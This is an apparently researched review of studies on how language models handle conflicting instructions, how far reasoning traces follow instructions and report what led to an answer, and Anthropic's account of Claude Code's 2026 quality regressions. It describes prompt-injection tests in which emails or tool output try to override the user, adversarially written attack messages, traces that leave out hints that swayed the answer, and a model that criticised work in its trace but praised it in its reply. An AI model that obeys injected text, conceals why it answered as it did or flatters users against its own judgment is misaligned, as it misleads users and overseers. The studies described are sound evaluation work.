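### Early tests of conflicting instructions

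IHEval contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks and presents each task in three versions. In the reference version, all the instructions appear in one user message. In the aligned version, they come from messages of different rank but agree. In the conflict version, a lower-ranking message contradicts a higher-ranking one.

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
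| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o's score fell by less than a point when the instructions were split between priority levels, but by almost 22 points when they conflicted. Qwen-2 72B had the highest score of any open model under conflict, at 48 per cent. GPT-4o's score fell further on formatting rules, the tasks closest to a style setting, dropping from 89.0 to 49.5 in single exchanges.

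These models are now old. IHEval also marks a response down if it asks for clarification or tries to satisfy both instructions, which is reasonable when the higher-priority instruction protects a password. But if a user's own settings contradict her request, she might well prefer a clarifying question to an 800-word answer she didn't want.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory formatting constraints, such as at least 300 words and fewer than 50. They put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The six models, all from around 2024, followed only the system prompt's constraint in 10 to 46 per cent of responses on average. Given a single constraint, they followed it 75 to 91 per cent of the time.

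The models' responses also rarely mentioned the contradiction. With the plainest wording, 20 per cent of Llama 70B's responses mentioned it, as did under 3 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If a forgotten preset had shortened a user's report, the response would usually not have explained why it was short.

When both constraints came from the user, so that neither outranked the other, all six models tended to write more sentences if one constraint asked for more and the other for fewer. The results for word counts varied by model. Qwen-7B strongly favoured the short answer and Llama 8B the long one. When a terse custom instruction conflicts with a request for detail, the outcome may therefore depend as much on the model's tendencies as on any rule about which instruction came later.

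### Can social cues outweigh formal rank?

Geng and colleagues also tried replacing formal rank with social standing. They put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to, for example, a chief executive and an intern. Their score counts only the responses that followed exactly one constraint:

priority adherence = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)

Here *R*₁ is the share of responses that followed only the favoured instruction, and *R*₂ is the share that followed only the other. The results in the table are percentages.

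| Model | System prompt over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* paper over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

The researchers conclude that social cues influence these models more than system and user roles do. Each model did score higher on every social cue than on formal rank. But the researchers never tested the two against each other, for instance by having the system prompt require French while the user cites a majority of experts in favour of English.

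The cue favoured each constraint as often as its opposite, so a model that ignored the cue should score about 50 per cent. The chief executive's authority hardly affected Qwen-7B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the chief executive. Only the appeal to a majority worked on all three models. The low scores for formal rank suggest that Qwen-7B and Claude favoured the user's message, which came last and contained the task. Some of the apparent advantage of social cues over formal rank may come from removing that difference in position.

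### Where a model goes wrong

A response that breaks the hierarchy doesn't reveal why. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, read models' reasoning traces to find the first of three steps that failed:

- Finding the instructions: the trace omits or misstates one that matters.
- Ranking them: the trace contains the right instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
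- Carrying out the decision: the trace settles the conflict correctly, but the answer doesn't comply.

A user whose custom instructions limit answers to 200 words might ask for 800. The model might miss the new length, give the old limit priority, or plan 800 words but write 300. The last failure resembles the execution gap that Senthil Kumar found on simple constraints.

Kariyappa and Suh used IHEval test cases in which the system prompt and the user message conflict, and inserted zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the two. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A program checked each response, and a language model then read the trace behind every failure and identified the step where it went wrong.

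Longer conversations generally led to more failures, especially on formatting rules. With no inserted exchanges, most of Qwen3.6's failures were in ranking the conflicting instructions. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to find the system prompt's rule. Gemma-4 shifted the same way but failed much less often.

Safety rules produced a different pattern. Qwen3.6 failed more often than the other two models, usually by ranking the instructions wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last step. In one such failure, its trace included the rule that the response must not contain a secret code, but the response contained the code. Conversation length therefore can't be the only difficulty, since a model can break a rule that appears in its trace.

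The boundary between finding and ranking is less clear than these results suggest. Kariyappa and Suh define a missed conflict as a ranking failure, but their scoring procedure counts it as a finding failure. A trace that mentions both instructions without noticing that they conflict could therefore add to the count of finding failures. The method also depends on the trace, which a low effort setting may shorten or remove. The model would then seem to miss more instructions even if its answers were no worse.

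### How one language rule disappeared

The paper's most dramatic result comes from a separate test of Gemma-4. The system prompt included the line "Only respond in English", and the user's last message asked the model to rewrite its previous response in French. The model kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time with one inserted exchange, and never with eight.

The model could still recognise the conflict, but it didn't use that information when carrying out the user's request. When Kariyappa and Suh asked it whether the French request contradicted a higher-ranking instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every length they tried.

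The fall to zero comes from one rule and one request, so it isn't a typical rate. The same model followed most of the formatting rules in the main experiment, even in long conversations. A translation request may also look like a natural exception to a rule about which language to use.

For settings, the effect could be harmful or harmless, depending on whose instruction the model stops following. If the council's chatbot starts exceeding its 150-word limit after eight exchanges, the council has lost control over the length of the chatbot's replies. But ChatGPT does what a user wants when it follows her new request over her old custom instruction, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

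Since the models could often spot a conflict when asked, Kariyappa and Suh had them check their own work. In one version, the model drafted a response, reviewed it against the higher-ranking instructions and rewrote it if necessary. This reduced failures on formatting rules by 81 to 99 per cent across Gemma-4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. However, the checks raised Gemma-4's median response time by 48 per cent. Claude also reported a conflict on 13.9 per cent of formatting prompts when the instructions agreed.

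### Does reasoning help with conflicts?

Switching reasoning on usually makes open models better at following the hierarchy. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested five models on IHEval's conflicts with reasoning off and on. They also tried a reminder in the system prompt to think about how the two sets of instructions relate and to prioritize the system prompt. They then trained each model to reason about such conflicts and tested it with the reminder in place. The table gives percentage scores under conflict.

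| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning and reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

Reasoning raised the three Qwen3 models' scores by 10 to 14 points when instructions conflicted. On IFEval, where instructions don't conflict, it lowered their scores by 1 to 2 points, which agrees with the small losses that Senthil Kumar measured. Reasoning may help with conflicts because the model has to work out which instruction applies, whereas an instruction like "use no commas" leaves nothing to work out.

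But some of the gain isn't specific to conflicts, because reasoning also helped on IHEval's aligned version, where the instructions agree. Qwen3-8B improved by 9.7 points in both versions, so its results don't show that reasoning particularly helps it rank instructions. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gained 15.4 points when instructions agreed and only 3.6 when they conflicted. The other three models did gain more under conflict, and the largest of them gained 28.2 points there, compared with 5.7 when instructions agreed.

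The training used 7,192 examples built from IFEval-style constraints. In half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten the user's request to contradict the system prompt. For example, one system prompt required at least eight highlighted sections, while the user asked for a concise five-step meal plan with no special formatting. A program rewarded the model when its answer obeyed the system prompt. Training with random rewards didn't improve IHEval scores, so the gain depended on which answers were rewarded, not just on extra training.

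Zheng and colleagues report an improvement of about 20 points when instructions conflict. This holds for the four smaller models, which gained 17 to 23 points over their best untrained version. Qwen3.6 gained only 1.5, because the reminder had already added 20 points without training. IHEval takes its formatting rules from IFEval, so part of the test resembles the training examples. The gains might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

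### Low and medium effort under conflict

At least one study tests effort levels directly. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts, five times each. Some conflicts were between a system prompt and a user. In others, text that a tool returned, such as an email, contradicted the user's request. The configurations include GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, at low and medium effort. The scores below are percentages of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction, averaged so that each category of requirement counts equally.

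| GPT-5.4 effort | System prompt against user | User against tool | User against tool: formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98.5 | 94.2 | 74.1 |
| Medium | 98.3 | 97.2 | 87.6 |

Effort made no detectable difference when the system prompt conflicted with the user. The 0.2-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs, and scores above 98 per cent left hardly any room to improve. Medium effort did help when a tool's text contradicted the user. About three-quarters of that gain came from formatting conflicts, such as an email or web page telling the model to answer in another language or add an emoji. Formatting is one of six equally weighted categories, and its score rose by 13.5 points.

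So a user who asks ChatGPT to summarise her emails might have some reason to avoid the lowest effort levels. But the comparison covers only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and two neighbouring effort levels, which may not match any setting on the current slider.

Better wording in the system prompt can raise scores at least as much as higher effort does. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored 93.7 per cent on tool conflicts with no guidance in the system prompt about trusting tools, and 99.5 per cent with a detailed warning. That is a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 3.0 from raising the effort. Across all 32 configurations, adding instructions to ignore attempts to override a system rule raised the average score on direct requests from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent.

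Models scored slightly lower when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt indirectly. If the system prompt bans the word "example", a user can conflict with it openly by asking for the word itself, or indirectly by asking for "a couple examples". McCauley and colleagues found average scores of 85.8 per cent for open requests and 83.1 for indirect ones, and Grok 4.20 with reasoning fell from 96.3 to 86.3. Conflicts with a forgotten setting are nearly always indirect, because the user doesn't realise that her request contradicts it.

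This evidence applies less directly to personality presets than to effort levels. The 48 types of requirement in IH-Benchmark include languages, banned words, topics and permitted tools, but not a warm or cynical tone, and Geng and colleagues say their experiments didn't cover tone. Tone is also harder to score than the presence of a banned word, because an answer can be partly friendly.

### Training a model to respect rank

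OpenAI's researchers have tried to train models to follow higher-ranking instructions more reliably. In IH-Challenge, each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", a blank for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the answer. A second model fills the blank with a message meant to make the model being trained break the high-ranking instruction, and adapts as that model improves. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so that a failure points to poor ranking of instructions rather than a hard problem.

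Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. The table compares it with the trained version, using OpenAI's internal tests.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
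| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The conflict tests came from real conversations in which people had tried to make earlier models fail, so the model hadn't just memorised the training tasks. It also became better at applying a safety policy in the system prompt, with unsafe behaviour falling from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent.

A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that looks suspicious, so Guo and colleagues included training tasks with harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. A model trained without these requests averaged 0.61 for helpfulness on safety tests, compared with 0.77 for the model trained with them.

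The trained model's answers still became less appealing. OpenAI lists the drops in chat preference and user preference under the heading "No capability regressions", although the paper reports slight regressions on both. The user preference score measures response style, which personality settings are supposed to improve. Guo and colleagues don't explain the drop, which happened even though they mixed in some ordinary writing tasks to protect the model's other abilities. The cause may be that the checking programs reward a correct "Yes" or "No" but give no credit for a pleasant or well-judged answer.

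## Can the user see and direct the reasoning behind an answer?

People who use the leading commercial models rarely see a reasoning trace. Depending on the product and its settings, they see a summary or nothing. They have some influence over what the model reasons about, but much less over how it writes the trace. In the main test of this, open models mostly did not follow instructions about the trace, although they often followed the same instructions in their answers.

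### What the products display

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the trace from developers who use their current models through the API. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide, no setting returns Claude's raw trace, but developers can get a summary written by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 and older models return the summary by default, while newer ones such as Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's guide to the Gemini API describe a similar arrangement, with summaries only on request. Developers pay for the whole trace whether or not they see a summary.

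Claude's app is more open by default. When Claude reasons, a section labelled "Thinking" appears above the response, and users can click it to read a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic says this can help them verify how Claude reached its conclusion. Sometimes Anthropic's safety systems flag part of the reasoning as potentially harmful, and the summary breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable.

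OpenAI's June 2026 help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, has the clearest description of what ChatGPT users could see. If a user chose Thinking, ChatGPT always showed what OpenAI calls a "Thinking trace", even when the reasoning was short. If she chose Instant and ChatGPT switched to Thinking on its own, it might show no trace. OpenAI doesn't specify on the page whether users saw the raw trace or a summary, but a summary is more likely, since OpenAI doesn't give the raw trace even to paying developers.

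GPT-6 has since replaced GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's page on GPT-6 in ChatGPT lists the thinking levels but does not describe what users see of the reasoning. According to the page, an answer may begin to appear while ChatGPT is still thinking, so the opening lines of a long report could reach the user before the model has worked out the rest.

| Product | What appears by default | What else is available |
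|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | A "Thinking trace" if the user chose Thinking; not always if ChatGPT switched to it | Not given |
| Claude app | A summary the user can open, when Claude reasons | Nothing further |
| OpenAI API | Nothing | A summary |
| Claude API, newer models | Nothing | A summary |
| Claude API, Opus 4.6 and older | A summary | Nothing further |
| Gemini API | Nothing | A summary |
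| gpt-oss, run on one's own computer | The full trace | – |

The same company can also show different amounts of reasoning in different products. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in the thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that Codex displayed only the headings of summaries, while the API could return detailed summaries.

Open models are the exception, because whoever runs them can read everything they write. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the full trace to their users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal information the developer meant to keep private, such as rules in the system prompt.

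### What disappears at low effort

When a model skips its reasoning, there is nothing to summarise for the user. Anthropic says that Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort and may do so at medium effort. It says Claude almost always reasons at high effort and always does at the two levels above that. However, in the experiment with 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 5 often wrote no visible trace even at maximum effort.

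So when no reasoning appears above an answer, either the model didn't reason or the software didn't show its reasoning. Developers can tell which by checking the number of reasoning tokens, which all three companies report with each response.

Without a trace or a summary, a user loses a chance to catch misunderstandings. Suppose the user with the flood report lives in a town that shares its name with a larger one. A trace might include the sentence "She probably means the larger one", which would alert her at once. Without it, she might read several pages about the wrong river before noticing.

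A summary can lose this kind of detail too. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a mistaken assumption made in passing may not seem like one. When Google replaced full traces with summaries in AI Studio, its tool for developers, a user complained in the Google forum thread *Massive Regression* that the change made it impossible to correct the model's wrong assumptions. One user's experience doesn't show how often summaries leave out something important.

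A visible trace also lets the user correct the model before it finishes. With GPT-5.5 Thinking, ChatGPT might begin with a short statement of its plan, and the user could add instructions while it was still working. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes how developers can let a user send a correction while the model is working, without losing the work already done. If the plan for the flood report mentioned a 300-word overview, the user could ask for 800 words instead. Correcting the model partway through is probably the most practical way to direct its reasoning, but it only works if the reasoning lasts long enough to interrupt.

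More text doesn't necessarily give the user more to check. In a sample from OpenAI's documentation, a model at low effort answers a question about the capital of France in six words. The 74-word summary of its reasoning discusses keeping the answer brief and possibly adding a hint of Parisian charm, which the answer doesn't contain. The summary includes nothing that would help a reader verify that the capital is Paris.

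Raising the effort may not lengthen the reasoning summary that the user sees. Google says its thinking levels and budgets apply to the raw trace, not the summary, so the trace could grow while the summary stays the same length.

Asking a model to include its reasoning in the answer is not a dependable substitute for seeing its reasoning trace. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse requests that try to draw out their internal reasoning this way. A model can still explain its answer, but that explanation is a separate text from the trace, written afterwards for the user.

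### Testing instructions about the trace

IFEval and MathIF check only the answer. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow instructions about how to write the reasoning trace. Each of its 300 prompts combines one such instruction with a question. The questions range from primary-school maths and science to competition maths and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond.

| Type | Instruction about the trace | Prompts |
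|---|---|---|
| Language | Use only one language, such as Chinese | 52 |
| Word limit | Stay under a number of words, such as 80 | 53 |
| Disclaimer | End with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI" | 49 |
| JSON | Wrap the reasoning in JSON | 47 |
| Capitals | Write in English, all in capital letters | 43 |
| Commas | Use no commas | 56 |

Some of these have obvious uses. Someone who reads French more easily than English might want the reasoning in French, and a developer might want it in JSON so that a program can process it. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the last two are less realistic, but include them to test how controllable the trace is.

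They tested six open models: two sizes of gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained to imitate R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, and Qwen3-235B. They left out Claude and OpenAI's commercial models because the companies don't release the reasoning traces. Programs checked whether each trace complied, and a model's score is the share of its traces that did.

For comparison, each model also received the same questions with a request to write out its reasoning in the answer and follow the instruction there. On average, the models complied in 57.3 per cent of answers but only 15.6 per cent of traces. Qwen3-235B complied most often in its answers, at 78.7 per cent, but in only 25.0 per cent of its traces.

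No model produced a reasoning trace in JSON or in capitals. The models did best on instructions about which language to reason in, where R1 scored 100 per cent and every model scored above 27. But 14 of the 52 language prompts asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 26.9 per cent. The weakest models may therefore have reasoned in English regardless of the instruction.

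The word limits also allow for some accidental success. Kwon and colleagues set each limit so that about 20 per cent of traces would meet it without being asked to. We can use this to estimate the score of a model that ignored every instruction, always reasoned in English and always used commas:

(14 + 0.2 × 53) / 300 ≈ 8 per cent

The average of 15.6 per cent is about twice that, and gpt-oss-20b's score of 11 per cent is only slightly above it. The true figure for accidental success is probably lower for most of the models. The paper's main text describes a separate word limit for each model, but according to its appendix, the limits came from gpt-oss-120b, which typically wrote the shortest traces of the six.

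The wording of the prompts could have contributed to the low scores. They included the instruction "Format your reasoning according to the following rule", which a model might apply to the explanation in its answer rather than to the trace. Kwon and colleagues checked this on three models by naming the markers that enclose the trace. The scores hardly changed, so confusion about the word "reasoning" is unlikely to explain those models' low scores. They did not check gpt-oss, R1 itself or Qwen3-235B.

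### A short answer with a long trace

In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly but its reasoning trace broke the prompt's word limit. The prompt asked for the sum of 10 and 5 and told R1 to use fewer than five words when reasoning. R1 answered "15", which would also have met the limit if it had applied to the answer.

The trace begins "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words." That sentence is 12 words long, so the trace broke the limit at its fifth word, and it continued past that sentence. A trace such as "Ten plus five: fifteen" would have complied.

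R1 restated the limit correctly while breaking it, so it can't have missed the instruction. Senthil Kumar found a similar execution gap between traces and answers, but in R1's case the rule and the violation are in the same sentence.

Someone who only wanted the sum loses nothing, but the failure matters to a person who set the limit to save money, because she pays for every word of the trace. If she were using a product that shows only summaries, she couldn't detect the failure. The summary "Adding the two numbers" has four words however long the trace is, and a summary in French could come from a trace written in English. Users of commercial products can give instructions about the trace, but they usually can't check whether the model followed them.

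### Hard problems, second attempts and extra training

Models followed instructions about the trace less often on harder questions. Kwon and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's accuracy on the five sets of questions and its score for following those instructions. The average across models was 0.78.

Longer traces on harder questions explain part of this for some models. After the researchers adjusted for length, the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for R1, but stayed at 0.60 or above for the other four. Each correlation rests on only five points, one per question set, so the individual figures are uncertain. The shared direction across all six models is stronger evidence.

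Models also follow instructions less reliably in their answers when problems are hard. For Qwen3-235B, the gap in obedience between answers and traces was 69.8 points on primary-school maths but only 26.2 on AIME problems. The gap can only have narrowed if obedience fell more in the answers than in the traces. This agrees with MathIF, where models broke more constraints on harder problems.

When a reasoning trace broke its instruction, Kwon and colleagues showed the model its previous attempt, told it that the trace hadn't complied, and asked the question again. Scores rose by 16.6 points on average, though every model stayed below 45 per cent. The researchers retried only failed attempts, so the scores could hardly have gone down. The gain was largest for word limits, and the researchers found that models often wrote less the second time because they were reviewing the conversation as well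 as solving the problem. A trace that is shorter for that reason can meet the word limit even if the model is no more careful about following the instruction.

Extra training raised scores more but lowered accuracy. The researchers collected reasoning traces from gpt-oss-20b and edited them to comply with an instruction. Simple programs put text into capitals, deleted commas, added disclaimers or wrapped the reasoning in JSON. GPT-4o translated or shortened other traces, and the researchers cut off any text that still exceeded a word limit. They then trained gpt-oss-20b on the edited traces.

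| gpt-oss-20b | Traces that followed the instruction | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 77% |
| After 238 examples | 27% | 73% |
| After 953 examples | 44% | 68% |

With 238 examples, the model's score on capitals rose from zero to 35 per cent, on disclaimers from zero to 14, and on JSON from zero to 9. It got worse at keeping to word limits, and improved at this only with the longer training.

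Kwon and colleagues think the loss of accuracy came from training on questions unlike those in the test. The cut-off traces might also have contributed, since Zavidnyi and colleagues found that training on reasoning that stops abruptly can make a model stop too soon. In either case, a developer who trained a model this way would lose nine correct answers in every hundred in exchange for a trace that followed instructions less than half the time.

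The researchers suggest that reasoning traces follow instructions poorly because reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer and gives little weight to the text before it. If so, a company could probably improve this by also rewarding traces that follow instructions. Whether it should depends on what the trace is for.

### Does the trace report what led to the answer?

A trace is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is separate from instruction-following and accuracy. R1's trace for 10 + 5 broke its word limit, but it could still be a faithful record of how the model got to 15. A trace could also follow an instruction to use only capitals yet leave out the real reason for the answer.

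Suppose the user with the flood report asks which barrier failed last winter and adds that she thinks it was the eastern one. The trace discusses rainfall and the age of the barriers, then concludes that the eastern one failed. If the model answers "None" when she asks again without the suggestion, her suggestion probably caused the first answer. A trace that never mentions that influence is unfaithful, even if everything in it about rainfall is true.

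Researchers test faithfulness in a similar way. They ask a question with and without a hint, find the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the trace mentions using it. Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and both models' traces usually left the hint out. These traces tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Both models are now old, and the tests did not compare effort levels.

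Comparing effort levels this way is harder than it sounds, because a model may write no trace at low effort. Imagine that researchers add a misleading hint to 100 questions and get these results:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by the hint | 40 | 20 |
| Of those, answers with no trace | 15 | 0 |
| Of those, traces that mention the hint | 10 | 8 |
| Faithful, out of all changed answers | 25% | 40% |
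| Faithful, out of changed answers with a trace | 40% | 40% |

The model looks more faithful at high effort only if the missing traces count as failures. The difference in the top row might matter more to a user, since the hint misled the model half as often at high effort.

The trace may omit the real cause of an answer, and the summary may omit part of the trace. Anthropic recommends the summary for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion, which is sound advice for finding errors that appear in the summary, such as a wrong date or a misread question. A summary with no visible errors is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, partly because an answer can depart from the decision in its trace, as Claude's did with the fashion company's name.

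### Should users be able to shape the trace?

Kwon and colleagues argue that reasoning traces should follow the user's instructions. A trace in the reader's own language is easier to read, a short one costs less, and a program can check a structured one for mistakes. They also expect traces that follow instructions to make it harder for models to take undesirable shortcuts and for malicious prompts to derail the reasoning. *ReasonIF* tested neither claim, and its results don't establish either one; a model can, for example, write its trace in the requested language or format and still take a shortcut.

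Privacy is another reason to want control, although none of the six types of instruction covers it. Suppose the flood-report user pastes in letters from her neighbours and asks the model not to repeat their addresses. If the model leaves the addresses out of the report but lists them in its trace, anyone who can read the trace can see them. OpenAI's advice about gpt-oss concerns the same risk for developers, since a trace can reveal a system prompt that the answer leaves out.

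The main argument against control is that a trace is useful partly because the model didn't write it to please anyone. The user who complained about AI Studio made this point, claiming that the model openly identified flaws in the user's work in the raw trace, but avoided them in the final answer and offered praise. If a Friendly personality also shaped the trace, that criticism might disappear from there too. The Oxford experiments make this plausible, since training models to sound warm made them more likely to agree with users' mistakes. However, Ibrahim and colleagues studied answers, not traces.

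Training a model to write traces that follow instructions carries a similar risk. The *ReasonIF* training examples were traces that software had edited after the model wrote them, so they no longer recorded exactly how the model had reached its answers. Deleting commas probably does little harm. Asking GPT-4o to shorten the reasoning is more worrying, because the shortened version might leave out a doubt or a false start that influenced the answer. A model trained on such examples may learn to write a neat account of its reasoning instead of an accurate one. Kwon and colleagues measured whether the traces followed instructions and whether the answers were correct, but not whether the traces were faithful to the model's reasoning, so their results don't show whether this happened.

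Much of this conflict goes away if the user's preferences apply to the summary. A separate model already writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, and it could presumably write them in Welsh, in bullet points or in 50 words without changing the trace. The summary might still omit things, as current summaries can.

Requests meant to reduce cost or protect privacy have to change the trace itself, because changing only the summary would leave the long trace and the neighbours' addresses behind it. A company could reasonably allow a word limit or a ban on repeating addresses, since these leave the model free to disagree with the user, and refuse an instruction such as "don't question my assumptions", which does not. However, the *ReasonIF* scores suggest that today's open models would often ignore both kinds of instruction.

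## Who should choose the settings, and what happens when a product changes them?

Users share control of a model's settings with the company that runs the product. The company can change a default, redefine a level or add a line to the system prompt, and users who changed no settings themselves may then get different results. Anthropic did this in early 2026 with Claude Code, a programming tool that reads, writes and runs code, and later published a detailed account of what went wrong.

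### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had got worse. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many found it increasingly failed to follow instructions, took unsuitable shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three causes, all in the software around the model. Developers who used the API directly were unaffected.

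| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A default |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A software fault |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A style instruction |

Anthropic set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. At that level the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

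*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the effort level affects how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user, as well as how much it reasons. Lowering the effort could therefore affect instruction-following indirectly, since the model can break a project's rules if they are in a file it no longer opens. Anthropic also warns that Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search or a check when it works from a long prompt.

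A bug unrelated to any setting deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, to make resuming cheaper and faster. The bug made the software clear it again on every later turn and keep only the most recent block.

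Suppose Claude decided early in a session not to change a function because other parts of the program depended on it. After the user's lunch break, the conversation would still include her messages and Claude's edits, but it might not include that decision, and Claude could rewrite the function. This would look to her like carelessness or low effort, but raising the effort wouldn't restore the lost reasoning. Nolan quotes a research manager at Microsoft who found that Claude ignored instructions even with effort set to max. The lower default can't explain his experience, because he had chosen the level himself. The deleted reasoning might explain it, though one person's complaint isn't enough to establish that.

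Anthropic set the word limits because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail." (In Claude Code, a tool call might open a file or run a test.) Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed that the limits caused a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

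As worded, the exception for tasks that need more detail covers only the final response. A coding model often uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what it will do next, so a 25-word limit there could leave it less room to plan or to notice an error. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems". But Anthropic doesn't report the effect of each limit separately, and it says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

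This is better evidence about a style instruction than most users' anecdotes, because Anthropic compared the same models with and without the line. It adds a coding example to the chatbot studies in which brevity sometimes made answers worse. However, the 3 per cent figure comes from a single test that Anthropic doesn't name, and the company was explaining its own mistake.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after 20 April. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better work. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five suspected problems at once, so the reported improvement can't show that the word limits were to blame.

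In these tests, Anthropic measured coding quality, which only partly reflects how well a model follows instructions. A program that ignores its specification is bad, but a model can also follow every instruction and still write code that fails. The claim that Claude Code became worse at following instructions therefore rests on users' complaints.

### Why the causes were hard to find

The lower default and the deleted reasoning overlapped from 26 March to 7 April but affected different people. The lower default didn't affect programmers who had set high effort by hand, and the deleted reasoning affected only those who returned to an old session. Users who compared symptoms found that they didn't match. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

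Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems either. Some staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a "corner case", were normal for some customers. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the report, and estimated that he did more prompting in old sessions than in new ones (Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

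The effect of the word limits may have been too small for any one person to notice. If a 3 per cent drop means three more failures in every hundred tasks, someone who gives Claude ten tasks a day would see one extra failure about every three days, mixed in with the failures that happen anyway.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, looked for a pattern in 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude used to read several files before making a change but had started editing sooner, with less context, and she linked this to a decline in reasoning. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning trace.

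His objection is serious for her claim about reasoning, because an outside observer can't tell a hidden trace from a missing one. It has less force against her finding about files, which came from the record of what Claude did. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that users had grown used to Claude and now noticed its flaws more. That might explain some of the complaints, but it wouldn't affect how many files Claude opened.

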